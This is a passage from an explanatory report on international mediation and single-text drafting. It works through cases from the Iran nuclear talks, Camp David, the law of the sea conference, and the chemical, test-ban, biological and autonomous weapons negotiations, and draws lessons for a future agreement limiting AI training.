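Mediators had more to do in the talks on Iran's nuclear programme, because the United States and Iran had had no diplomatic relations since 1980. Iran said its programme was peaceful, while Western governments feared that it would use its enrichment plants to make fuel for a bomb. Oman, which was on good terms with both countries, helped to free three American hikers held in Iran and then arranged secret meetings between American and Iranian officials, beginning in 2012. The Omanis carried messages and hosted the meetings, but the Americans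 and Iranians bargained face to face. The meetings prepared the way for the interim deal of November 2013, in which Iran limited its programme in return for some relief from sanctions.

Oman's mediation was only part of what persuaded the two sides. Sanctions were hurting Iran's economy, Iranians elected a president in June 2013 who had promised to seek a deal, and American negotiators signalled that they might accept a small enrichment programme under close inspection. Without that concession, the two sides could have exchanged messages through Oman for years without reaching an agreement.

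The talks on a full agreement also included Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. European Union diplomats coordinated the talks by convening meetings, looking for compromises and managing much of the drafting. The EU was not neutral, since it had imposed its own sanctions on Iran, but Iran accepted it as coordinator.

Two officials with scientific training joined the talks in February 2015 and took on the hardest technical questions. Ernest Moniz, the US energy secretary, was a nuclear physicist who had taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, had earned his doctorate there.

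Moniz and Salehi had an easier task than the scientists of 1959, because the American government had already decided how much risk it would accept. It wanted Iran to need at least a year to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, up from an estimated two or three months. This "breakout time" would give other countries at least a year to respond.

The two scientists could then trade one limit against another. Enriching natural uranium for one bomb takes roughly 5,000 units of enrichment work, and one of Iran's basic centrifuges does a little less than one unit a year, so about 5,000 centrifuges would need roughly a year. A stock of partly enriched uranium would shorten the time, because Iran would already have done some of the work. The final agreement, reached in Vienna on 14 July 2015, allowed Iran to enrich with 5,060 centrifuges and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched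 uranium.

The Iran talks suggest that governments negotiating an AI agreement could first decide how much warning they need of a forbidden training run, then ask experts which combination of limits on chips, power and computing time would provide it. These figures would be less stable than Iran's, because a better algorithm can make existing chips more productive, and centrifuges don't improve that way.

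### From the "final text" to war

President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018, although international inspectors had found that Iran was keeping to its main limits. Iran began to exceed them a year later. When talks on restoring the agreement opened in Vienna in April 2021, Iran refused to meet the Americans directly, so European diplomats carried proposals between the two sides.

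On 8 August 2022 the EU circulated what it called a "final text" and asked for a decision. Iran sent back comments, the United States answered them, and by September the effort had stalled. Iran wanted UN nuclear inspectors to close an investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites, and it wanted assurance that a later American president would not withdraw from the deal again. The EU could provide neither, because the inspectors answered to their own agency and no American negotiator could bind a future president without a treaty or a law.

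Oman mediated again in 2025, with five rounds of talks in Muscat and Rome between April and May, but the United States came to insist that Iran give up enrichment entirely, and Iran refused. A sixth round was due on 15 June. Israel attacked Iran two days before it, and the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June. Oman was mediating once more in February 2026 when American and Israeli strikes began a larger war.

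Pakistan and Qatar then took the lead. A ceasefire followed in April, and in June the two sides signed a memorandum that gave them 60 days, with a possible extension, to reach a final settlement (Subash, 2026, *US-Iran technical negotiations to resume next week*). Their first round of talks, at the Swiss resort of Bürgenstock, ended with reports of "encouraging progress", but within weeks they were fighting again. SAMAA TV's *Iran confirms indirect US talks via Pakistan, Qatar* reported that the two sides were talking through mediators, amid news that Iran would halt its strikes for as long as the United States paused its bombing. *Behind the denials* (Vujanovic, 2026) reported that in early August the two governments had still not met directly since Bürgenstock and were giving conflicting accounts of the negotiations.

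Indirect talks resumed around the UN General Assembly in September, without a breakthrough. By 1 December the negotiations had been at an impasse for months, according to Naharnet's *Mediator Qatar says efforts ongoing to revive US-Iran talks* (2026). The most urgent dispute was now over shipping rather than uranium. Iran was trying to control traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, and the United States was blockading Iranian ports. On 6 December the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reported that Pakistan and Qatar were seeking a quick deal.

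This deadlock has badly hurt both sides. According to Zartman's theory, that should make them more willing to settle if they also see a way out. But Oman's experience shows that a mediator can bring enemies into talks without being able to stop one of them, or an ally outside the talks, from attacking between rounds. After two such attacks, Iran has reason to wonder whether the next invitation to talk is sincere.

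### The treaties that had no mediator

The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated their main nuclear treaties without an outside government as mediator, although Finland, Austria and Switzerland hosted talks. The first agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in 1972, capped missile launchers and restricted missile defences. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished a class of ground-launched missiles, and the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 cut long-range weapons.

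US and Soviet negotiators found their own ways to do a mediator's job. During SALT, Henry Kissinger, then the US national security adviser, bypassed the official delegations and bargained in secret with Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington. In July 1982 the chief INF negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, drew up a package that neither government had authorised during a walk in the woods near Geneva. Both governments rejected it, but it gave them a compromise to consider that neither had publicly proposed.

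Mediators failed to resolve the dispute over inspections in 1962 and 1963, but the United States and the Soviet Union later agreed to inspections without a mediator. The INF Treaty allowed American inspectors to visit Soviet missile bases and keep watch outside a missile factory. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, wanted to reduce the cost and danger of the arms race and was much less attached to secrecy than Khrushchev had been. His change of policy made inspections possible, which no wording of an invitation clause could have done.

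Mediators may still have something to offer a superpower. Governments tend to call one in when they cannot talk to each other, so direct talks start with an advantage. By the time Washington and Moscow signed the INF Treaty, they had embassies, a hotline dating from 1963 and two decades of practice at negotiating. Direct talks also sometimes failed. The SALT II treaty of 1979 never took effect because the US Senate did not approve it.

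The United States and China are in this respect much more like the Cold War superpowers than like the United States and Iran. Their presidents meet, and their officials already discuss AI. A go-between like Oman would add little unless relations broke down. Help of the kind Pugwash gave in 1962 might be more useful, when outsiders suggested a technical arrangement that either government would have found awkward to propose.

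### Nuclear talks at the end of 2026

No treaty has limited the American and Russian nuclear arsenals since New START expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Russia had offered to respect the treaty's main limits informally for another year, but the United States never formally replied (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). Russia then said it would stay within those limits for as long as the United States did.

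That promise is much weaker than the treaty was. Russia's offer did not include verification, as the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* points out, and the two sides have lost the treaty's data exchanges and its standing commission for resolving complaints.

Trump wants a new treaty that includes China. In February China again declined to join disarmament talks, saying the United States and Russia should cut their far larger arsenals first. American and Chinese officials have met quietly this year, on the sidelines of other meetings, to discuss an American allegation that China has resumed nuclear testing.

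On 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi and President Vladimir Putin of Russia held the first three-way meeting of their countries' leaders, in Shenzhen. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Their statement set out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), but Xi did not repeat the demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first. That may be a small opening, or it may only have been a host's courtesy. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Experts on the Significance of Trump, Xi, and Putin’s First Trilateral* (2026), Michael Froman judged that "optics took precedence over substance".

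AI may also have been under discussion. Eight days before the summit, The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) relayed a South China Morning Post report that the three governments were discussing a joint commitment to restrict AI in their nuclear arsenals. The declaration they issued covers UN reform, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials and the nuclear dialogue, but contains no such commitment.

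The dialogue itself is in doubt. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, said the day after the summit that there were no grounds to expect formal arms control talks, either with the United States alone or with China as well. *Trump invokes Yalta talks as he outlines vision* (Abdalla, 2026) reports that Trump cast doubt on whether the United States would reduce its arsenal.

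## How single-text drafting works

In single-text drafting, a third party writes a proposal, asks each side what is wrong with it, revises it and asks again. The eight non-aligned states that proposed a compromise on nuclear inspections in 1962 instead wrote their memorandum once and left the two sides to argue over what it meant. Simmons, in *A History of Roger Fisher's Single Negotiating Text*, credits single-text drafting to Fisher, a Harvard law professor. Fisher and William Ury made it famous in *Getting to Yes* (1981), though they said they had learned of it from Louis Sohn, a colleague who worked on the law of the sea.

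### The steps

The drafter begins by asking each side why it wants what it demands. A government that insists on 12 inspections a year may mainly want to be sure that nobody could finish a forbidden training run between visits, and other terms might achieve that too. The drafter then writes a rough draft, tells both sides that they do not have to accept it, and asks them what is wrong with it and why.

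The drafter revises the text, asks for more criticism, and repeats this until no further change seems likely to help one side without hurting the other. Each side has to decide only at the end, when the drafter presents the final version and asks for a yes or a no, without amendments. A careful drafter also promises each side that if it alone says yes, the drafter will not tell the other.

*Overview of the One-Text Procedure*, a guide for negotiators, describes a procedure in which one drafter or team alone controls the wording and everyone else may only critique it. If delegations insert their own sentences, the process becomes drafting by committee.

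Governments more often exchange rival proposals, as when the United States asked for seven inspections and the Soviet Union offered three. Each proposal belongs to the side that wrote it, so moving towards the other side's text looks like a defeat. In a large conference, a secretariat may combine the proposals into one document and put square brackets around the disputed words. This compilation shows where states disagree but leaves every option open, and 30 disputed passages with two versions each allow more than a billion different treaties.

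A rolling text is a shared draft that negotiators update from session to session, usually with brackets around the words they still dispute. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining of the ocean floor beyond national waters, is writing its rules for commercial mining this way. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–25 July 2025* (2025) described the draft as "heavily bracketed". A year later, delegates were working on the third version of a consolidated text, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). Brackets in a rolling text normally stay until states agree to remove them, whereas the keeper of a single text chooses wording straight away and then finds out who objects.

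### Why criticising is easier than conceding

In the earlier example, neither A nor B wanted to make the first concession on inspections. B risks much less by telling a drafter that 12 inspections would disrupt its data centres. The drafter also learns B's reason for objecting as well as the number it objects to, and can use both to revise the text.

Who wrote a draft also affects how people judge it. In an experiment that the psychologist Ifat Maoz and colleagues reported in 2002, Israeli Jews gave a peace proposal written by their own government a lower rating when the researchers attributed it to the Palestinians. A draft from a third party avoids some of this suspicion if both sides consider the drafter fair.

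A complete draft also makes it easier to trade issues against each other. In an invented example, states A and B are negotiating inspections of data centres. A cares most about short notice, because it fears that B would use the time to hide a breach. B cares most about restricting what inspectors see, because it fears that they would steal its models. Each state privately gives points to the possible terms:

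| Terms | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 6, 9 or 12 inspections a year | 0, 10, 20 or 30 | 30, 20, 10 or 0 |
| 2, 7 or 21 days' notice | 50, 20 or 0 | 0, 10 or 20 |
| Access to records only; also machine rooms; also stored models | 0, 10 or 20 | 50, 20 or 0 |

A will refuse any agreement that gives it fewer than 65 points, and B will refuse any that gives it fewer than 55. The drafter doesn't know any of these numbers and hears only complaints.

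| Draft | Inspections | Notice | Access | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 7 days | Records and machine rooms | 40 | 50 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 days | Records and machine rooms | 70 | 40 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 days | Records only | 60 | 70 |
| 4 | 9 | 2 days | Records only | 70 | 60 |

The first draft compromises on every issue and satisfies neither state. A complains most about the notice period, so the drafter cuts it to two days, which makes the draft worse for B. B complains most about the machine rooms, so the drafter closes them to inspectors. The draft now falls slightly short of A's minimum, and A complains about the number of visits. The drafter raises the number to nine, and both states accept.

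The three issues allow 36 agreements, and this is the only one both states would accept. If they had settled each issue separately by meeting near the middle, they would have ended up with something like the first draft and given up.

The procedure does not stop anyone from bluffing. Suppose A pretends the fourth draft is still unacceptable. A drafter who believes this might raise the number of inspections to 12, which would give A 80 points but B only 50, and B would refuse. A final yes-or-no question discourages the bluff, because A would be risking an agreement it prefers to none. But A has to believe there will be no fifth draft, so the drafter must be willing to let the talks fail, as the mediators must be in the model by Hörner and colleagues.

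### Camp David

President Jimmy Carter used the method on a much harder dispute in September 1978, when he invited Egypt's President Anwar Sadat and Israel's Prime Minister Menachem Begin to Camp David, the presidential retreat in Maryland. *Roger Fisher* (2013), a tribute in the *Harvard Law Review*, credits Fisher's advice with helping the negotiations.

Israel had occupied Egypt's Sinai peninsula since the 1967 war. Sadat opened with a tough plan, although he had privately given Carter a list of concessions he could make. After three days of bitter meetings, Sadat and Begin stopped bargaining face to face. The Americans wrote their own draft, took it to each delegation separately and kept revising it. On 17 September, after 13 days and about 23 drafts, Sadat and Begin signed two framework agreements.

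Because the Americans wrote the drafts, neither leader had to accept the other's proposal, or commit himself to one clause before he had seen the rest. The Americans could also separate the issues the two sides could settle from those they could not. Under one framework, Israel would return Sinai, and Egypt would make peace and limit its forces there. The other, in much vaguer language, promised self-government to the Palestinians of the West Bank and Gaza. The leaders could not agree on Jerusalem, so they stated their positions in separate letters.

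Carter did more than draft. In its review of research on leadership in negotiations, *The Power of the Chair in International Bargaining* (Tallberg, 2002) distinguishes leaders who get agreement by "arm-twisting and side-payments" from those who invent options and broker deals. Carter did both. When Sadat prepared to leave on 15 September, Carter warned him that walking out would end Egypt's relationship with the United States. Begin did not want to give up Israel's airfields in Sinai, and the Americans promised to help build two replacements in Israel. The peace treaty took another six months and a trip by Carter to Cairo and Jerusalem. Congress then approved about $4.8 billion in extra grants and loans for the two countries.

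A drafter without money or influence might still have found the exchange of land for peace, which had been the obvious bargain since Sadat's visit to Jerusalem in 1977. But such a drafter probably could not have kept Sadat at Camp David or replaced the airfields. No outsider has comparable influence over both Washington and Beijing, so the method would probably work less well in talks on AI than it did at Camp David.

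The method also did little for people who had no part in the drafting. Neither the Palestinians nor Jordan had a delegation at Camp David, although the plan for the West Bank and Gaza gave Jordan a role. Both rejected the plan, and it was never carried out. Egypt and Israel both helped shape the text, and their treaty has lasted more than four decades.

### From alternatives to one text on the law of the sea

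The Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea, which opened in 1973, had to produce rules for almost every use of the oceans, from fishing to the passage of submarines. Many states would accept one part of the treaty only if they got what they wanted in another, so delegates treated the whole treaty as a package. They also hoped to adopt it by consensus.

In spring 1975, about 140 states met in Geneva for the Third UN Conference on the Law of the Sea without a common draft. On the largest group of issues, they had a paper of "main trends" that set out the alternatives. The conference's president, Hamilton Shirley Amerasinghe of Sri Lanka, asked that the chairs of the three main committees each write a single text, and the conference agreed on 18 April. About three weeks later, on the last day of the session, delegates received the three texts, which contained 304 articles in total.

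These were chairs' texts, since each chair took responsibility for a draft, but the conference used them together as a single text. That July, Amerasinghe added a part on settling disputes, and in its introduction he called it a "procedural device" that bound no delegation (United Nations, *Informal single negotiating text (part IV)*, 1975). Beesley, a Canadian diplomat who chaired the conference's drafting committee, recalled in *The Negotiating Strategy of UNCLOS III* (1983) that delegates insisted on the term "negotiating text" rather than "negotiated text". The chairs revised their texts in 1976 and merged them in 1977, and further revisions followed until 1980.

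Some of the texts reflected more prior agreement than others. The second committee's chair could draw on articles that informal groups had already worked out (Stevenson and Oxman, 1975, *The Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea*). Jens Evensen of Norway led one of these groups, which included legal experts from about 40 countries. The chair's text included a territorial sea of up to 12 nautical miles and an economic zone of 200, and the final treaty kept both figures.

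The drafts survived partly because of anchoring, the tendency of a first version to shape what follows. *The Third United Nations Law of the Sea Conference* (1976), by a group of private citizens advising the US government, warned that such drafts "tend to take on a life of their own". A state that dislikes a clause has to object and then persuade others, while the clause's supporters can stay silent. This kept delegates from reopening old disputes where the chair had started near agreement, but it was much less helpful on mining.

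### The power of the drafter

Manganese nodules are lumps of metal on the deep ocean floor. Developing countries wanted a new international authority to control mining of the nodules, while industrial countries wanted guaranteed access for their companies. In a working group under Christopher Pinto of Sri Lanka, the Americans suggested that each applicant offer two sites of equal size and let the authority choose one to reserve. An applicant would have little reason to offer a poor site, because it would not know which of the two it would keep. Pinto tried to build a compromise around reserved sites, but the developing countries rejected his version.

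In May, the committee's chair, Paul Engo of Cameroon, submitted a text that strongly favoured the developing countries. American accounts differ on why. *The Third United Nations Law of the Sea Conference* blames Engo for rewriting Pinto's draft, but Stevenson and Oxman, who had served on the US delegation, report that Pinto's more balanced revision missed the deadline.

The versions differed greatly in how easily a minority could block important decisions. Engo's text reserved six of the 36 seats on the authority's council for countries with a major stake in seabed minerals, and required two-thirds plus one, or 25 votes, for such decisions. If every member voted, those six countries would have needed six allies to block one. Pinto's revision gave industrial countries nine seats and required three-quarters, or 27 votes, so the nine would have needed only one ally.

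Tallberg (2006), in *Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations*, argues that governments give a chair this much power because they need a mediator who hears in private what each of them would accept. They also let the chair replace competing proposals with one text. As a result, the chair knows more than any delegation about where agreement is possible and controls what delegates discuss. A chair can use these advantages to choose the agreement it prefers among several that everyone would accept.

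Suppose A would settle for 60 points instead of 65 in the scored example. Both states would then accept either the third draft or the fourth. A drafter who favoured B could stop after the third and call it final, and A might never learn that it could have had more.

Tallberg expects chairs to have less room for such favouritism under consensus, where they have to satisfy every state, than under majority voting. States can also limit it by electing a chair from a country with moderate or weak views on the subject. Tallberg describes a rival theory in which chairs restrain themselves because everyone expects them to be impartial. *Why Do Only Some Chairs Act as Successful Mediators* (Walker and Biedenkopf, 2020) found that negotiators in climate talks let a chair mediate when they trusted the chair's competence and good faith.

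Engo lost some of that trust. In 1977, after Evensen had led weeks of talks on the seabed, Engo changed the resulting text before it went into the merged draft. Elliot Richardson, the head of the US delegation, denounced both the changes and how Engo had made them. The following year the conference ruled that no chair could alter the text alone and any change needed widespread support in a full meeting. By Beesley's account, the president and the committee chairs then judged together whether a proposal would bring consensus closer.

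### A computer model of seabed mining

Delegates also had to work out how much the authority could charge a mining company before mining became unprofitable. Nobody knew, because nobody had mined nodules commercially. According to Fisher and Ury, India proposed that companies pay $60 million in advance for each site, and the United States proposed no advance payment.

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led by J. D. Nyhart, had built a computer model of a mining project's costs and earnings. It showed that India's fee, payable about five years before a mine earned anything, would make mining almost impossible. For a company that needs a return of 15 per cent a year, paying $60 million five years early is as costly as paying about $121 million when the income starts. But the model showed that a project could bear some advance payment. India and the United States both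 changed their positions.

The developing countries had reason to be suspicious, because the US government had helped to pay for the research. Quaker and Methodist groups organised seminars where delegates could question the researchers, and it helped that the results were awkward for the Americans too. In *The computer as mediator* (1981), the negotiation scholar James Sebenius argued that a model which negotiators consider independent lets them abandon a position without seeming to give in to an opponent. Nyhart and Samarasan later wrote that the model had helped to bring consensus. In *The Elements of Negotiation Management* (1987), they recommended that negotiators build such models together, which would expose unrealistic assumptions early.

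The final treaty let a company pay either 5 per cent of the value of its metals for the first ten years and 12 per cent after that, or lower rates plus a share of its profits. The second option moved some of the risk from the company to the authority. American and Chinese experts could use a similar model to compare limits on chips. But *The computer as mediator* also warned that a model may be irrelevant when the negotiators' basic values clash, as soon happened with the Americans.

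### A refusal after eight years

On 2 March 1981, as delegates gathered in New York for what many hoped would be the last session, the new Reagan administration announced that it was not ready to conclude the treaty. In *Law in the Making*, Richardson, who had by then left the delegation, described the consternation this caused.

The US administration objected in principle to an international body limiting production and requiring companies to share technology, so a better estimate of mining costs could not settle the dispute. Koh, a Singaporean diplomat who had succeeded Amerasinghe as president of the conference, maintained in *The Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea* (1983) that the production limit would never restrict anyone. The Americans produced 66 pages of amendments, and Beesley and other diplomats from 12 smaller industrial countries tried until the final hours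 to find a compromise.

On 30 April 1982 the United States asked for a vote, the conference's first on a matter of substance. The treaty passed by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. Israel, Turkey and Venezuela joined the United States in voting no, but for different reasons. The Soviet Union, Britain and West Germany abstained.

The refusal exposed a drawback of making criticism easy. A government that has only commented on a draft has promised nothing, even if the drafter has spent years accommodating it. Three American presidents had influenced the text before Reagan took office, but he had no obligation to accept it. A change of government could have ended ordinary negotiations just as easily, but in those a state makes concessions in its own name along the way, and these are a little more embarrassing to withdraw.

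The text still influenced the United States, which had rejected it. In 1983 Reagan announced that the country would follow the treaty's rules on traditional uses of the oceans, such as navigation, and claimed a 200-mile economic zone. In 1994, when commercial mining had still not begun, governments rewrote the mining rules to suit the industrial countries and dropped both the production limit and the payment schedule that the model had helped to produce. The United States signed the new agreement, but the Senate never approved the treaty, and in 2025 the government moved to start seabed mining on its own, according to an AFP report carried by TerraDaily.

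The law of the sea negotiations took nine years. If an AI text took as long, negotiators would have to keep revising any limit on training compute while still arguing about principles.

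## Chairs' draft texts in weapons treaties

The committee chairs at the law of the sea conference wrote their texts when bargaining had barely begun. Chairs of weapons talks have usually let delegations spend years filling a rolling text with disputed wording in brackets before asking governments to accept a clean draft.

Adolf von Wagner of Germany wrote a chair's draft for the chemical weapons talks in 1992, and it became a working treaty. Jaap Ramaker of the Netherlands wrote one for the nuclear test ban talks in 1996, which became a treaty that has never taken effect. Tibor Tóth of Hungary wrote one for the biological weapons talks in 2001, but it didn't lead to a treaty. In talks on autonomous weapons between 2024 and 2026, Robert in den Bosch, another Dutch diplomat, kept a rolling text and revised it enough for every state to accept, but only by cutting much of what its supporters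 wanted.

### Chemical weapons, 1992

Governments had been discussing a complete ban on chemical weapons since 1961. Since 1984 they had been revising a shared draft, called the rolling text, in the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva. They made the hardest political decisions shortly before the chair's draft. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush dropped an American demand to keep a small stockpile until every state able to make chemical weapons had joined the treaty. In January 1992 the conference told its chemical weapons committee to aim for a final agreement that year.

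In March Australia's foreign minister, Gareth Evans, presented a complete model treaty. It kept the language that delegations had already agreed on and filled the gaps with compromises. Australia insisted that the model was not meant to replace the rolling text. According to a Federation of American Scientists chronology, the United States applauded the effort, although the draft differed from American positions on several important issues. By showing that a finished treaty was possible, Australia probably made it easier for von Wagner to write one.

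Von Wagner worked fast, taking 12 weeks to get from a first working paper to a revised draft. The Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons* (1992) lists the chair's first working paper on 18 May and eight papers in reply on 4 June from groups of developing countries that included China, India, Iran and Pakistan. He issued a full draft on 22 June. In July, thirteen developing countries jointly proposed amendments, and Russia, Cuba and Peru each proposed their own. He issued the revised draft on 10 August.

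In the Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992), von Wagner wrote that the committee had asked him for a chairman's draft, and that on most subjects he recorded what delegations had agreed or nearly agreed. He wrote his own solutions on four subjects: some details of surprise inspections, checks on ordinary chemical plants, export controls between members, and the lists of controlled chemicals. He also used his critics' proposals. The ban on using riot-control agents such as tear gas in war, which delegations settled only in the last week of talks on the June draft, came largely from one of the developing countries' papers.

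Russia had inherited the Soviet stockpile, and in February 1992 it announced that it could not guarantee to destroy its weapons within the agreed ten years. Von Wagner sent the Russians a questionnaire but had to finish his June draft before they answered. He kept the ten-year deadline but let states start slowly and catch up later, and allowed a state to ask the full membership for an extension. The final treaty capped that extension at five years. The compromise kept Russia in the treaty, though Russia and the United States finished destroying their weapons only in 2017 and 2023, well after the last permitted date of 2012.

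### Trial inspections and the chemical industry

In 1984 the United States proposed that inspectors should be able to demand access to almost any site at short notice. In *Inspections on Request*, Cooper (1990), an adviser to the British delegation, described the scope of these "challenge inspections" as a particular difficulty. Governments wanted to search their rivals' bases without opening their own to spies, and by 1991 American officials had become wary of their own proposal.

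Governments reduced this difficulty by holding trial inspections at their own factories and bases, and they reported the results in Geneva. The committee's papers for its final year alone include reports on trials by Switzerland, Australia and Spain. Britain held trials at sensitive military sites and concluded that hosts could protect unrelated secrets by covering equipment, switching off screens or letting inspectors pick a few rooms at random. The treaty adopted this approach, known as managed access.

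Under the final terms, any member can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, and the host cannot refuse. The treaty organisation's 41-member executive council can stop an inspection it considers abusive, but only if three-quarters of its members, or 31, vote to do so within 12 hours. As a concession to the host, inspectors may have to wait up to 108 hours after reaching the country before they enter the site.

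The chemical industry also helped. Iraq had made poison gas in the 1980s with materials and equipment from Western companies, which brought the industry bad publicity and tighter export controls. At a conference in Canberra in 1989, industry representatives promised to support a ban. Trade associations then advised negotiators on declarations and on protecting business secrets, and companies opened plants for trials. The companies also had a commercial motive, since the treaty would restrict trade in some chemicals with countries that stayed out.

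Industry and governments still disagreed about how many ordinary plants inspectors should visit. The final treaty postponed inspections of plants that made no listed chemicals until its fourth year in force. Von Wagner had wanted a text that was clear about basic duties but let such details "mature and evolve" in practice.

Egypt, Iran, Pakistan and others put statements on the record in August 1992, but no state blocked the draft Chemical Weapons Convention. The treaty could take effect once any 65 states had ratified it and 180 days had passed. It opened for signature in Paris in January 1993 and took effect on 29 April 1997.

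### The test ban, 1996

The Conference on Disarmament next negotiated a complete ban on nuclear tests. By early 1996, the rolling text contained more than a thousand brackets. Australia again offered a model treaty, and so did Iran. Ramaker, who chaired the negotiating committee, issued his own text on 28 May and revised it in June.

Ramaker benefited from the work of an international group of seismologists, who had been preparing and testing a monitoring network for two decades. The main nuclear powers had also decided that they could do without tests. In 1995 the United States and France declared that the treaty should ban every nuclear explosion, however small. The American weapons laboratories, which had opposed earlier bans, received a large programme of computer simulation and laboratory experiments for maintaining warheads without tests.

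The last big dispute among the nuclear powers was about on-site inspections. The United States wanted them to be easy to start. China suspected that the Americans would use them for spying and wanted the treaty's 51-member executive council to approve each one by a two-thirds majority, or 34 votes. Ramaker's June draft required a simple majority, or 26. In early August American and Chinese officials settled on 30, and Ramaker put that number into his text, though he refused to reopen most of the rest.

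The rule for inspecting a suspected nuclear test is the reverse of the rule for chemical weapons. A nuclear test inspection needs 30 governments to vote yes, so 22 that vote no or abstain can block it. A chemical weapons inspection goes ahead unless 31 governments object, so 11 supporters are enough. When the United States and China compromised on 30 votes, they settled how many governments would have to share a suspicion before inspectors could act on it, a question scientists could not have answered for them.

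India then blocked the text. It complained that the nuclear powers had promised no date for giving up their weapons, and objected to the rule on entry into force. Russia, China and Britain had insisted that the treaty take effect only after 44 named states with nuclear reactors had ratified it. The list included India, Pakistan and Israel, because the nuclear powers did not want to bind themselves while these three remained free to test. India saw the rule as an attempt to force it to join.

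Because the conference worked by consensus, India could stop it from adopting the text and even from sending the text to the UN General Assembly. Australia therefore took an identical text to the assembly, which decides by vote. On 10 September 1996 the assembly adopted it by 158 votes to 3 (India, Bhutan and Libya), with 5 abstentions.

This got around India's veto over the wording, but India and every other state on the list of 44 can still keep the treaty out of force by not ratifying it. The United States signed in 1996, but its Senate voted against ratification in 1999. China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have also signed without ratifying, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. If Ramaker's text had used the chemical weapons treaty's rule, which required ratification by any 65 states, the ban would have bound its members within a few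 years, though perhaps with fewer nuclear powers among them.

The treaty has still had some effect. Its monitoring network operates, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea have openly tested nuclear weapons since 1996. But its members cannot request an on-site inspection until it enters into force, so nobody has used the hard-won 30-vote rule.

### Biological weapons, 2001

According to an introduction by Bob Mathews on The Trench, a website about chemical and biological disarmament, the success of 1992 looked like something of a case study for future arms control. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. Negotiators began work in 1995 on a protocol that would add declarations and visits, and adopted a rolling text in 1997.

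By early 2001 the negotiators still disagreed on hundreds of passages. On 30 March their chair, Tóth, issued a "composite text" of about 210 pages, which kept the agreed language and proposed compromises for the rest. Under this text, states would declare certain laboratories, vaccine plants and biodefence programmes. Inspectors would visit some declared sites at random, and the host would control what they saw. They could also investigate a suspected breach if the protocol's executive council allowed it.

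Dozens of governments spoke in favour of finishing the work, but on 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States could not accept the text and that no redrafting would change this. The group dispersed in August without agreeing even on a report. That December, the United States proposed ending the group's mandate, and the convention's review conference broke up.

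The Americans argued that the protocol would catch few cheats. A careful cheat would not declare an illegal site, and inspectors could miss illegal work even at a declared one. Equipment that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons, and a small team can clean it in hours. Suppose a country declares 50 sites, one of which hides illegal work, and inspectors visit three at random each year. They would have a 6 per cent chance of visiting that site in a given year and about a 46 per cent chance over ten years, and even then they might see only a vaccine plant.

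They also argued that the visits would expose secrets. American companies led the world in biotechnology, where a strain of bacteria or a production method may be a valuable trade secret, and the main American drug industry association had opposed random visits for years. The government ran the largest biodefence programme and did not want to show potential attackers where its defences were weak. It also feared that the protocol would weaken the export controls it coordinated with allies.

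Supporters replied that nobody had promised certainty, but that a false declaration would give intelligence agencies something to check and force a government to keep its cover story consistent through every visit. They said hosts could protect secrets through managed access, as they already did under the chemical treaty. Britain and several other countries had tried this at biological sites. Some supporters also pointed out that Tóth had weakened the visits partly to satisfy the Americans, who then complained that the visits were weak.

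The two sides disagreed about whether a weak check is better than none. The Americans thought that a cheat could use a clean report as cover, while their critics thought that even occasional visits would deter some cheating. In terms of the earlier calculation, the Americans believed that inspectors would barely reduce *p*, the chance of secret cheating, while causing a large *S*, the harm from exposed secrets. That harm would fall mainly on the country with the most to hide from competitors, as it would for frontier AI. The critics' argument about secrets seems stronger, since the host controlled access, but it leaves open whether such visits would find anything, which the Americans doubted.

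The United States may have had mixed motives for rejecting the protocol. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that American agencies had secretly built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and a small plant that could make germs, to study the threat. The government said this was lawful defensive work, but critics suspected that it had rejected the protocol partly to avoid declaring such projects.

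Tóth might not have succeeded even without the American refusal. In May 2001 China, Iran, Pakistan and a few others insisted that the bracketed rolling text remain the basis for negotiations. After the Americans refused, these governments never had to show whether they would have accepted his compromises.

### Autonomous weapons: a text for 128 states

The talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a framework treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2023 its members told a group of experts to draft, by consensus, elements of a possible "instrument", without saying whether this would be a treaty. The group's chair, In den Bosch, combined states' proposals into a rolling text in 2024 and revised it from session to session. Unlike von Wagner, he had not been asked to resolve the last disputes himself.

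His draft covered weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator carrying out those tasks. The version of 18 December, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), prohibited autonomous weapons that could not comply with the laws of war, or whose effects users could not anticipate and limit as those laws require. It called on states to ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control" by limiting targets, area and duration and by being able to deactivate the weapon in time. States would review their own weapons and investigate their own incidents, and the draft provided for no international inspectors.

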